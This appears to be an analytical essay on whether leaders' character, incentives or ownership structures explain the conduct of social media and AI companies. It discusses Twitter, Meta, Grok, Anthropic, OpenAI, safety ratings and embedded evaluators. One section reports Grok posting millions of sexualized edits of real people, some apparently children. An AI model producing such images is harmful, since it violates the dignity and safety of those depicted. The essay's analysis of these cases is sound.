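Whether a leader's traits matter depends on how much freedom the leader has to act. Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein called this freedom managerial discretion when they introduced the concept in 1987. It depends on the industry, the company and the leader, who may or may not notice an option. Discretion is broader than D, the amount a leader can give up and stay in charge, because it covers every kind of decision. For example, a leader needs discretion to pursue a bold plan that investors love, but gives up nothing by pursuing it.

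Their theory was meant to settle an old argument over whether leaders or circumstances shape companies, by proposing that each side was right about some companies. The evidence mostly fits the theory. Wernicke and colleagues found a CEO effect of 32.7% in industries that give leaders a lot of latitude and 27.0% in those that give little. They found a difference of about the same size between companies with plenty of spare resources and companies with few. Quigley and Hambrick report that earlier studies found larger CEO effects on profit in fast-growing industries than in slow-growing ones, and in the United States than in Japan.

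Ownership also seems to matter. Quigley, Chirico and Baù (2022), in *Does the CEO effect on performance differ in private versus public firms?*, compared 1,501 large private companies in Sweden with 178 listed ones. The CEO effect on return on assets was 23.8% at the private companies and 16.6% at the listed ones. When they matched companies by industry, size and profitability, the gap widened, with effects of 27.6% and 16.4%. Private companies' leaders don't have to meet quarterly targets or satisfy stock analysts. But they often have a few powerful owners watching them, which can restrict a hired manager, though not a leader who is also the controlling owner.

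Averages from ordinary listed companies may understate the influence of a founder with voting control. Most chief executives in these samples have boards that can dismiss them after a bad year. Founders who never left are often missing from the data. When founders are included, the studies usually attribute the effects of the business model they chose long ago to the company rather than to them.

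The method cannot estimate the effect of a leader who has had no predecessor or successor, so the figure for such founders is unknown. More freedom also doesn't guarantee unusual behavior. Hambrick and Finkelstein, quoted by Quigley, Chirico and Baù, wrote that discretion "allows change and variations but does not ensure it." A founder whom no one can remove may still choose whatever brings in the most revenue.

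A small CEO effect is just as easy to misread, because it may mean only that companies choose similar leaders, as when investors screen the candidates in the opening section's example. Quigley, Crossland and Campbell describe an argument that the pressure to be similar grows as people rise through a company.

### The romance of leadership

People tend to give leaders too much credit for success and too much blame for failure. In 1985, James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich called this the "romance of leadership." The tendency is strongest when results are extreme. Quigley, Crossland and Campbell explain that the media also focus more on leaders when a company or the economy is doing well, regardless of what the leaders did.

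The attention magazines give chief executives only loosely follows their influence. Quigley, Crossland and Campbell counted every *BusinessWeek* cover from 1950 to 2009 and found that the share showing a single chief executive peaked at nearly 60% in the early 1950s, when Quigley and Hambrick's estimates of the CEO effect were lowest. The later rise, from only one issue in 1981 to more than a third of issues in 1999, is therefore weak evidence that leaders became more important.

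People could easily make this mistake about social media and AI companies, because the companies' results are extreme, their leaders are famous, and few outsiders understand the ranking systems and training methods that produce the harm. Explanations that rest mainly on a famous leader's personality therefore deserve some suspicion.

But leaders can have a large influence even if observers exaggerate it, so the romance of leadership doesn't prove that leaders are unimportant. It also casts little doubt on firsthand evidence of what a leader did. For example, the reliability of Mira Murati's testimony about what Sam Altman told her doesn't depend on how much credit he deserves for OpenAI's success.

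The belief that chief executives matter may also be self-fulfilling. Quigley and Hambrick suggest that boards that expect a leader to transform the company look harder for someone charismatic, pay them generously and give them great freedom. The leader then has more effect, for better or worse, and the next board expects even more. Investors who accept shares with few votes because they trust a founder may likewise increase that founder's effect on the company.

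## What happened when the leader changed or the incentives changed

Twitter got a new owner in October 2022 but at first kept the same advertisers, so it comes close to a test of how a new leader affects a platform. At Meta in January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg stayed in charge while the government changed. AI companies allow another comparison, because several of them compete with one another, and sometimes deal with the same customer, yet make different choices.

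### Twitter under Elon Musk

Elon Musk completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter on October 27, 2022, and made himself chief executive. Most of the staff soon left, including many who worked on trust and safety. The company, which Musk renamed X, disbanded the outside council that advised it on moderation and reinstated several influential accounts it had suspended for promoting hate.

In *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) compared English-language posts from before the purchase with posts from Musk's whole time as chief executive, which ended in June 2023. They collected posts in five random five-minute periods a day and kept those containing a term from a list of slurs. They then used scoring software to remove posts that were probably not toxic or were mainly sexual. The researchers read 100 of the remaining posts and judged 91 harmful. For comparison,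 they collected ordinary posts containing the words "thing," "any" or "tell."

| Estimated weekly average | Before the purchase | After the purchase | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | +49% |
| Ordinary posts | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |
| Likes on hate posts | 4,158 | 7,066 | +70% |
| Likes on ordinary posts | 64.0 million | 84.6 million | +32% |

Hate posts therefore rose by about 38% relative to ordinary posts. The increase in likes on ordinary posts is less certain, because the paper gives it as 24% in one place and 4% in another, and neither matches the averages. The figures for particular kinds of hate are also uncertain. Posts with transphobic slurs rose from an estimated 115 a week to 418. But the researchers sampled only 25 minutes a day, so they collected about two such posts a week before the purchase and seven after it.

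Hickey and colleagues don't claim that Musk caused the increase. It began just before he took over, perhaps because users expected him to loosen the rules as he had promised. The US midterm elections came less than two weeks after the purchase. The largest spike, in April 2023, coincided with a controversy over a beer advertisement featuring a transgender influencer. Even without the worst week, the increase is still 44%.

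Musk's own actions are better evidence about leadership than users' posts. In July 2023 he wrote on the site that advertising revenue had fallen by about half and that the company was losing cash because of this and its heavy debt. That November, in an onstage interview, he crudely told the advertisers who had left to go away. An owner who cared mainly about ad revenue would have tried to win them back.

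This supports the view that leaders matter. Critics of the advertising model might not expect that advertisers were pushing for more moderation and that a leader with strong opinions about speech resisted them. A leader with discretion can give up money for any cause, not only for safety.

However, the purchase changed Twitter's ownership and debt as well as its leader. Twitter's previous chief executives answered to a board and public shareholders, who could have dismissed them for losing half the ad revenue. Musk took the company private, so he had much more discretion than they did. He also financed the purchase with about $13 billion of debt that the company had to repay. Anyone running the company with that debt would have had a reason to cut staff, including moderators, although the debt also made losing advertisers more damaging.

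Musk's promise about spam shows how little a leader's wishes can achieve on their own. Before buying Twitter, he vowed to "defeat the spam bots or die trying," but Hickey and colleagues found no drop afterward in activity by coordinated accounts, which often spread spam or propaganda, and some signs that bots had become more common. Users and advertisers both dislike spam, so he also had an incentive to keep his promise. He may have lacked the staff or the methods, or cared about it less than he said.

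### Meta under a new government

On January 7, 2025, less than two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States, allow more political content and narrow its definition of hate speech. Meta would also rely more on users' reports and less on automated detection, according to NYU Tandon's *277 million more harmful posts could flood Facebook and Instagram, study says*.

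Meta's slogan for the changes was "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes." Its argument was reasonable, because automated systems remove many harmless posts and the people who wrote them have a fair complaint. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta said it had halved its moderation mistakes by the time of its first report under the new rules.

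Critics had a simpler explanation, that Meta had given in to the political right, as the title of Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* shows. When a reporter asked Trump that day whether Zuckerberg was responding to his past threats, Trump said, "Probably." Meta had a lot to lose from a hostile government, because the Federal Trade Commission was suing to break it up and the trial was due that spring. Ten current and former employees told Platformer that the changes would probably lead to much more harmful speech.

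Meta measures harmful content as a share of all content views. On Facebook, violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views in the last quarter of 2024 to about 0.09% in the first quarter of 2025, according to a summary by AllMind AI. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributed the increases mainly to a surge in people sharing such content in March.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, found much larger effects in a narrower analysis of nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the changes. *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026) reports that violent threats quadrupled and harassment more than doubled, affecting lawmakers of both parties. *Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed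 Its Speech Rules* (2026) cites Meta's own figures showing that the company roughly halved its proactive enforcement, meaning action it takes before anyone complains.

Meta replied that hate speech had stayed at about the same share of views throughout 2025, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. But Meta had narrowed its definition of hate speech, so a steady figure could hide an increase. CCDH's study is limited too, because it doesn't compare Meta with a platform that kept its rules. Trump's first months back in office might have provoked more threats anyway, though the six months before the changes included a presidential election, which would also have made people angry.

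This case supports the incentive account of Meta's decision, however large the harm was. Zuckerberg had the same voting power in the company, users and advertisers as before, and the largest change was in Washington politics. According to CCDH's report, which ASIS International (2026) summarizes, he had argued in 2019 that rules against intimidation protect speech because frightened people stop talking. If his principles had decided the matter, an election should not have changed his position.

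Zuckerberg may have wanted looser rules all along, though. By his own account, concern for free expression had led him to allow the plastic surgery filters years before Trump's return. If so, earlier pressure from advertisers, journalists and Democrats had pushed him into more moderation than he liked, and the new government removed some of it. Either way, Meta's conduct changed when its incentives did. But a leader with firmer views might have accepted the political risk, and no one could have fired Zuckerberg for that.

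### Grok and the sexualized images

In late December 2025, people began using a new image-editing feature in Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress strangers. They replied to a photo on X with a request such as "put her in a bikini," and Grok posted the altered picture publicly.

CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok made between December 29 and January 8. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualized, which implies about three million in total, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH also estimated that 23,000 images appeared to show children. That estimate is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized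 Images*, separately estimated that at least 1.8 million of the images were of women.

Musk joined in at first, reposting pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. On January 9, the company restricted the feature to paying users. It added more limits after Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, called the situation disgusting and after Indonesia and Malaysia announced they would block Grok (Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026)).

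Money does not explain the delay well. Musk controlled the company and restricted the feature within days once governments objected, so he could have restricted it sooner. His reposts suggest that he found the trend funny before he treated it as a problem.

But xAI was also behind larger rivals and had promoted Grok as a chatbot with fewer restrictions, so permissiveness was partly a way to attract customers whom more cautious companies turned away. Shocking pictures also bring attention to X, which sells ads. These incentives were real, though Musk had chosen them.

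Musk loosened restrictions at both Twitter and xAI, which makes the character explanation more plausible. The two cases aren't independent, however, because xAI took over X (formerly Twitter) in 2025, and Grok's images spread on X after Musk had already cut its moderation.

It is also hard to tell how much worse xAI was than its competitors. Outsiders could count Grok's images because it posted them publicly, but they can't count what people make privately with ChatGPT or Gemini. One competitor, Meta, reported in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that between November 2025 and January 2026 it removed more than 344,000 ads for "nudify" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, and sent legal warnings to 46 companies that had advertised them. But removing ads for someone else's app is much easier than restricting a popular feature of one's own.

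### Anthropic's promise not to sell ads

On February 4, 2026, five days before OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, Anthropic promised to keep ads out of Claude. The company wrote in *Claude is a space to think* that ads would be incompatible with making Claude "a genuinely helpful assistant for work and for deep thinking," and that users wouldn't see sponsored links beside their conversations.

Anthropic also used the promise as a sales pitch, buying a Super Bowl commercial to mock the idea of ads in chatbots. Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026) suggested that ads could become the main difference between AI brands. Ticong (2026) explains in *Anthropic Says Claude Will Stay Ad-Free* that Anthropic relies on subscriptions and sales to businesses rather than ads.

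By a rough calculation, the promise to keep Claude free of ads may cost Anthropic little. OpenAI's ads were bringing in about $2.50 a year for each weekly user by early December. If Claude had 50 million users who might see ads, which is an invented figure, ads would earn Anthropic $125 million a year at the same rate. Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, so at that pace it would be giving up less than 2% of its annual cash flow. The promise could pay for itself if even a few large business customers trust Claude more because it has no ads.

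The difference between the two companies' customers is therefore enough to explain why one sells ads and the other doesn't. Dario Amodei may well believe that ads would corrupt Claude, but a chief executive who cared only about money could also have promised not to run them. The promise would become good evidence of character if Anthropic kept it after gaining hundreds of millions of free users and running short of cash.

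### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic's dispute with the US military is a better comparison because several AI companies were dealing with the same customer. Much of the detail comes from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out facts that neither side disputed.

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude's use and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without human control. It argued that surveillance law didn't yet account for AI and that Claude wasn't reliable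 enough to control such weapons.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, and cut it off from the Pentagon's contractors too. Or he might use emergency powers to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

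Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

Anthropic told the court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about working with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

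This is the strongest evidence here that AI companies' leaders differ in what they will give up. Hegseth had described the punishment before Amodei refused, so Amodei was willing to give up at least as much business as he expected Anthropic to lose. He probably expected to lose less than billions, since he could hope that a court would block the measures, as Lin did a month later. But he surely expected to lose more than it cost to keep ads out of Claude.

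The customer, the Pentagon, also wanted fewer safeguards. It complained that Anthropic wouldn't let Claude do what it asked. This is some evidence against Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang's argument that the market rewards safety.

But Anthropic had to please its researchers as well as its customers. A group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If Anthropic had given in, it could have lost staff and damaged the reputation it uses to sell to businesses. A purely commercial leader might also have refused after weighing those losses against the Pentagon's threats, although billions of dollars seems like a lot to give up for goodwill.

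The comparison with OpenAI is also imperfect. OpenAI said its agreement had safeguards, which Amodei dismissed in a memo to his staff as "safety theater." If those safeguards worked, the two companies' positions were closer than they appeared. Amodei's refusal was also narrower than it sounds. Anthropic's limits were only contract terms, and the company couldn't see how the military used Claude or enforce the limits technically. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), after a US strike in the war with Iran that reportedly killed about 120 children, Amodei admitted he didn't know how the military had used Claude but said the use didn't violate Anthropic's limits because a human made the final decision.

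Also on February 24, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training models that it couldn't make safe. The same leader gave up one costly commitment and defended another in the same week. His character alone can't explain both decisions, but how much each commitment could cost the company can. Anthropic might not have survived the long pause that the old promise could have required, whereas it could survive losing the Pentagon's business.

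The refusal may not have changed what the military could do, because other companies were willing to supply it. If competitors will sell what a scrupulous leader refuses to sell, the refusal mainly keeps the leader's own company from taking part.

The courts have disagreed about whether the government's response was legal. In August, Lin ruled that it had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and she struck down the designation along with Trump's ban. Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by 2 to 1 in September. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during military operations. Lin had found that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model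 once the military has it.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues on behalf of a conservative think tank that a company can refuse the government's business, but the military can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. If the designation stands, other AI companies will learn that refusing the government can be expensive, no matter who runs them.

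### How AI companies compare on safety

Single disputes can be unrepresentative, so broader ratings help. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit working to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine AI companies in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, protection for whistleblowers and military use, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas against absolute standards, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. An A is 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

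| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not rated | F | 0.33 |

Anthropic scored about four times as high as xAI, a wider gap than would be likely if competition left companies no choice about safety. But no company did well, and none got above a D+ for its plans to prevent AI from threatening humanity's survival. The experts also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause. The scores fit a race in which companies can choose how careful to be, but only up to a fairly low limit.

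The institute's grades are weak evidence about leaders' character. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that Meta rose from sixth to fourth under Zuckerberg while xAI fell from fourth to seventh under Musk. Neither man's character is likely to have changed in half a year. Legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching, and several companies, including Meta and xAI, had published fuller safety policies. The institute thinks the Chinese companies' grades largely reflect China's regulations. But Z.ai scored almost twice as high as DeepSeek under the same government, and Mistral came last despite being based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI laws.

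The ratings also reward openness, which isn't the same as safety. The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores. Perhaps careful companies are more willing to answer, or perhaps answering earns better grades. The indicators include whether a company took part in the survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute organized. A company could reasonably do neither and still test its models well.

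The institute hopes its ratings will create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards" and offset the rewards for putting profit first (Future of Life Institute (2026)). This pressure will work best on companies whose customers or employees care about safety. xAI's failing grade probably drives away few of the people who chose Grok because it has fewer restrictions.

### The cases side by side

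In every case, more than one thing changed or differed.

| Case | What changed or differed | What stayed the same | What followed | What confuses the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter, 2022 | The owner and chief executive | The advertising model and, at first, the advertisers | Looser moderation, about 50% more hate posts, and half the ad revenue lost | Hate rose before the purchase; new debt, staff cuts and private ownership |
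| Meta, 2025 | The US government | Zuckerberg, his voting control and the advertisers | About half as much proactive enforcement and, in CCDH's study, four times as many violent threats to lawmakers | Zuckerberg may already have wanted looser rules; political anger may have risen anyway |
| Grok images, 2026 | Governments began to object | Musk and the product | Limits on a feature that had made about three million sexualized images in 11 days | xAI sought users who wanted fewer restrictions; rivals' images are private |
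| Ads in chatbots, 2026 | The leaders and the sources of revenue | The race to build better models | OpenAI sold ads and Anthropic refused | Refusing costs Anthropic little and helps its brand |
| Pentagon contracts, 2026 | The leaders | The customer and its demand | Anthropic refused and OpenAI made a deal | OpenAI said it had safeguards; refusing may have helped Anthropic keep staff |
| Safety ratings, winter 2025 to summer 2026 | Legal deadlines came closer | Zuckerberg at Meta and Musk at xAI | Meta rose and xAI fell | The institute added two indicators, and the grades reward openness |

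## Whether ownership and board rules can hold against revenue

Twitter lost about half its ad revenue under Elon Musk, but he stayed in charge because he owned the company. This supports a third view, that control determines how much character and incentives matter. Control means who can appoint and dismiss the leader, and whose interests those people must serve.

In the opening rule, D is the amount a leader can give up and stay in charge, and W is the amount the leader is willing to give up. Control rights set much of D. They can also let someone else overrule a leader whose W is too low.

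### Four devices and who can use them

*Founder voting shares* protect one person or a small group. Most of Meta's shares carry one vote, but a special class, nearly all of it owned by Mark Zuckerberg, carries ten. Someone who held the whole special class would need only about 9% of the company to match everyone else's votes. Zuckerberg owned between 13% and 14% in 2025, which gave him about 61% of the votes. In 2019, outside shareholders cast roughly two-thirds of their votes for replacing him as chair, but the proposal failed. Only the founder can use these shares, and they protect callous decisions as much as generous ones.

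A *nonprofit parent* owns or controls the business and has no shareholders of its own. Its directors owe their duty to its charitable purpose, and the state attorney general is the main party who can sue them for neglecting it.

The directors of a *public benefit corporation* must weigh its public purpose along with profit, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce this, so a teenager harmed by the company's product can't use this law. At a listed company, those suing must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Courts also accept almost any informed and disinterested decision, so a board could comply whether it favored revenue or safety. The status is also easy to give up. Musk founded xAI as a public benefit corporation in 2023, and it quietly dropped the status the next year.

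Anthropic's *Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which elects most of the company's directors, is the newest of the four.

### Why ethical shareholders may not be enough

Many shareholders dislike harming people, but ordinary ownership often doesn't stop companies from doing harm. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales explain why in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). The economist Milton Friedman had argued that companies should make money and leave their owners to do good with it. Hart and Zingales reply that this works only when owners can undo a harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. A Walmart shareholder who worries about mass shootings can't use a dividend to undo the sale of a high-capacity magazine, but Walmart can choose not to sell it.

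They then show how a takeover can defeat shareholders who agree with each other. The following numbers are invented. A company with 1,000 equal shareholders has given up a product that would earn $100 million and do $150 million of damage to outsiders. Each shareholder forgoes $100,000. But each also counts a dollar of harm to outsiders as a tenth of a cent of personal loss, so each would count the damage as a $150,000 loss. Any shareholder with the deciding vote would therefore keep the product off the market.

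Now a bidder who plans to sell the product offers each shareholder $50,000 more than their shares are worth. Anyone who refuses will later be forced to sell without the premium. If one person's refusal has a 1% chance of stopping the bid, selling troubles that person's conscience only as much as losing $1,500 would, and it brings in $50,000, so everyone sells. The bidder has paid $50 million extra for a company that will earn $100 million more, and the company goes on to cause the harm that nearly all the owners would have voted against.

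Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift. Directors who think they have a legal duty to maximize the company's market value contribute to it, because they will recommend the bid or start selling the product themselves before a bidder appears. Hart and Zingales would rather let shareholders vote on such policies and have directors follow the result.

Founder shares prevent takeovers because no bidder can win without the founder's support, but they also make other shareholders' votes pointless. Meta now relies on one owner's conscience instead of those of millions of shareholders, which is good only if that owner's moral standards are at least as demanding as theirs.

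### OpenAI fires its chief executive and takes him back

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Donations couldn't pay for the computing power it wanted, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary whose first investors could earn at most 100 times their money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and was legally bound to the mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit humanity. OpenAI warned investors that this duty came before their profits. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake.

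On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman for a lack of candor. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, who lost his position as chair and resigned from the company that day. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but it had no seat on the board and learned of the removal only minutes before the public did.

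Many of OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake. They owned equity, and investors were about to buy some of it at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. On Monday, Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group, and it told OpenAI's staff that it would have jobs for them too. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, also signed.

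Late on Tuesday, the company announced an agreement for Altman to return. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Adam D'Angelo, the fourth director who had voted to remove Altman, stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

No court or shareholder overruled the directors. According to The New York Times, OpenAI's executives warned that letting the company collapse would violate the board's duties, and Toner answered that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. That was a defensible reading of the law for a charity's director. But while the directors had legal control of the company's name, contracts and software, they couldn't stop 700 employees from leaving.

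### Why both sides claim the case

People who think character explains more than incentives can point to the firing. Without pressure from investors or competitors, the directors who voted for it dismissed a chief executive at the height of his success because they didn't trust him. Directors chosen to protect an $86 billion valuation would probably have kept him.

People who think incentives matter more than character can point to Altman's return the following Tuesday. His supporters controlled the staff and computing power the company needed to operate, and many of them stood to lose money if he stayed away. Microsoft's offer to hire the staff worked much like the takeover bid in Hart and Zingales's argument, except that it was for people instead of shares. One more signature on the employees' letter hardly changed the outcome, but anyone who refused to sign risked being left behind at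 a company that was falling apart.

I think the incentive explanation is stronger here, though by less than people often assume. The employees had reasons besides money to sign. Many liked Altman, and the board had given them almost no evidence against him. Sutskever had about seventy pages of memos, and we don't know how many employees would have signed if the directors had shown them the memos. The episode shows that a board can lose to the people it depends on, but it is weaker evidence that a better-prepared board would also have lost.

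### The 2025 restructuring

Interconnects' autumn 2024 essay *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* argued that AI companies can raise about $100 billion only by looking normal to traditional investors, and that OpenAI's nonprofit was one of the last structural obstacles to becoming a normal company. That December, OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up control. Former employees and charities objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the power to challenge the plan, were examining it. In May 2025, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control.

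The restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025. The for-profit company became a public benefit corporation and the limits on investors' returns disappeared. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The attorneys general let it go ahead on conditions, including these:

- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
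- On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the foundation's board can require precautions, and can stop a model's release.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

Interconnects was therefore about half right. Investors got uncapped returns, and SoftBank, which would have invested much less without a restructuring that year, got one. But the foundation kept control, and the second condition is stricter than the law for ordinary public benefit corporations, whose directors can trade safety off against profit.

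The conditions depend on who enforces them. Nearly the same people sit on both boards, so the foundation's directors would mostly be overruling themselves. The foundation also now has a large financial interest in revenue. At the company's $500 billion valuation at the time, the foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, so a safety decision that took 1% off the company's value would cost the foundation $1.3 billion. A conscientious director could believe that the money would do more good in medical research than delaying a release would do for safety. OpenAI hasn't announced any case of the committee stopping a release against the wishes of the company's executives. If the directors dismissed a chief executive again, they would still need the staff to stay.

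### Whether Anthropic's trust has ever cost it money

Formally, the trust has more power at Anthropic than any outside investor. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, describes the company's seven-seat board shortly before the stock market listing. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, preferred shareholders had elected one director, and the trust could fill the other four seats. But one of the trust's seats was vacant, so if the shareholders' directors and the trust's directors had disagreed in early October, the vote would have been tied at three each, and Dario Amodei would have won because the chief executive breaks ties.

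Outsiders can't fully check the trust's powers because the agreement governing it isn't public. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. loops found nothing in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation that lets other shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the private agreement. Anthropic said in 2023 that sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

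The trust's visible decisions have been to appoint directors. They are Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. All three know how to oversee a big company, but none is known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good body for governance but not for AI safety.

There is no public example of the trust making Anthropic give up revenue that its executives wanted. The clearest opportunity came in February 2026, when the company withdrew its promise to stop training models it couldn't make safe. The policy then in force required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust. The trustees may have agreed that the promise was badly designed, or objected privately and lost. They may also have influenced other decisions without anyone hearing about it, since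 executives often don't propose things they know a board could refuse.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. That may well be true, but he was in charge each time, so these sacrifices are evidence about his own W. The real test of the trust would come if a chief executive wanted to keep revenue that the trustees wanted to give up.

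### What the stock market listing changes

The listing in November gave the public a share in Anthropic's profits but very little say in how it makes them, because the trust and the co-founders kept control. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that this could protect long-term research from impatient investors. But it also leaves a small group to decide what Claude may be used for.

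The founders' power also limits the trust. By Mowshowitz's reading of the company's filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and it will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. That makes it mainly a succession plan. It could stop a future hired chief executive from putting revenue first, but it is a weak check on Amodei and his co-founders, who are running the company during what he calls the most treacherous stretch.

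Giving employees a part in overruling the trust is also risky because they own shares whose price would fall if the trust ordered a costly delay. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to defeat their board, while Anthropic's would have a formal way to overrule the trust. Many of Anthropic's staff joined because they care about safety and might take the trust's side, but OpenAI's staff had also joined a nonprofit's mission and still opposed its board.

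Outside investors can still sell their shares, and a lower share price would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money for the computing power it has promised to buy and to hire people with stock. Mowshowitz thinks the company was already adjusting to investors before the sale, since it played down in its filing both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic also indicated in the filing that it wouldn't slow down alone. Less than two weeks after the listing, though, it paused the release of its next frontier model and delayed training. So far, the new shareholders haven't taken away the founders' discretion.

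### Outside evaluators inside the companies

The directors who fired Altman complained that they didn't know what they were being asked to approve, and a board in that position can't resist pressure for revenue. One possible remedy is *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company, examine its models and safety practices, and publish what they find. They have no votes and can't stop a release, but a chief executive can't filter everything they learn.

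Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September 2026, and Altman responded the same weekend with a promise that OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access" too. But two people familiar with the negotiations over the terms said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that trade secrets would reach their rivals. One idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work.

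On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from the nonprofit METR. OpenAI followed on November 16 with four organizations, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three of these arrangements have fairly detailed public terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
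| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Approved staff for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Selected models, training records and researchers | A handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and selected safety tests |
| What they can publish | Their risk assessments, and whether redactions affected the findings | Two reports, including what they couldn't assess | A report on released models only, including which requests for access OpenAI refused |
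| What the company can do | Require redactions, but not veto a report | Request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | Approve the staff, decide on further access and request redactions |

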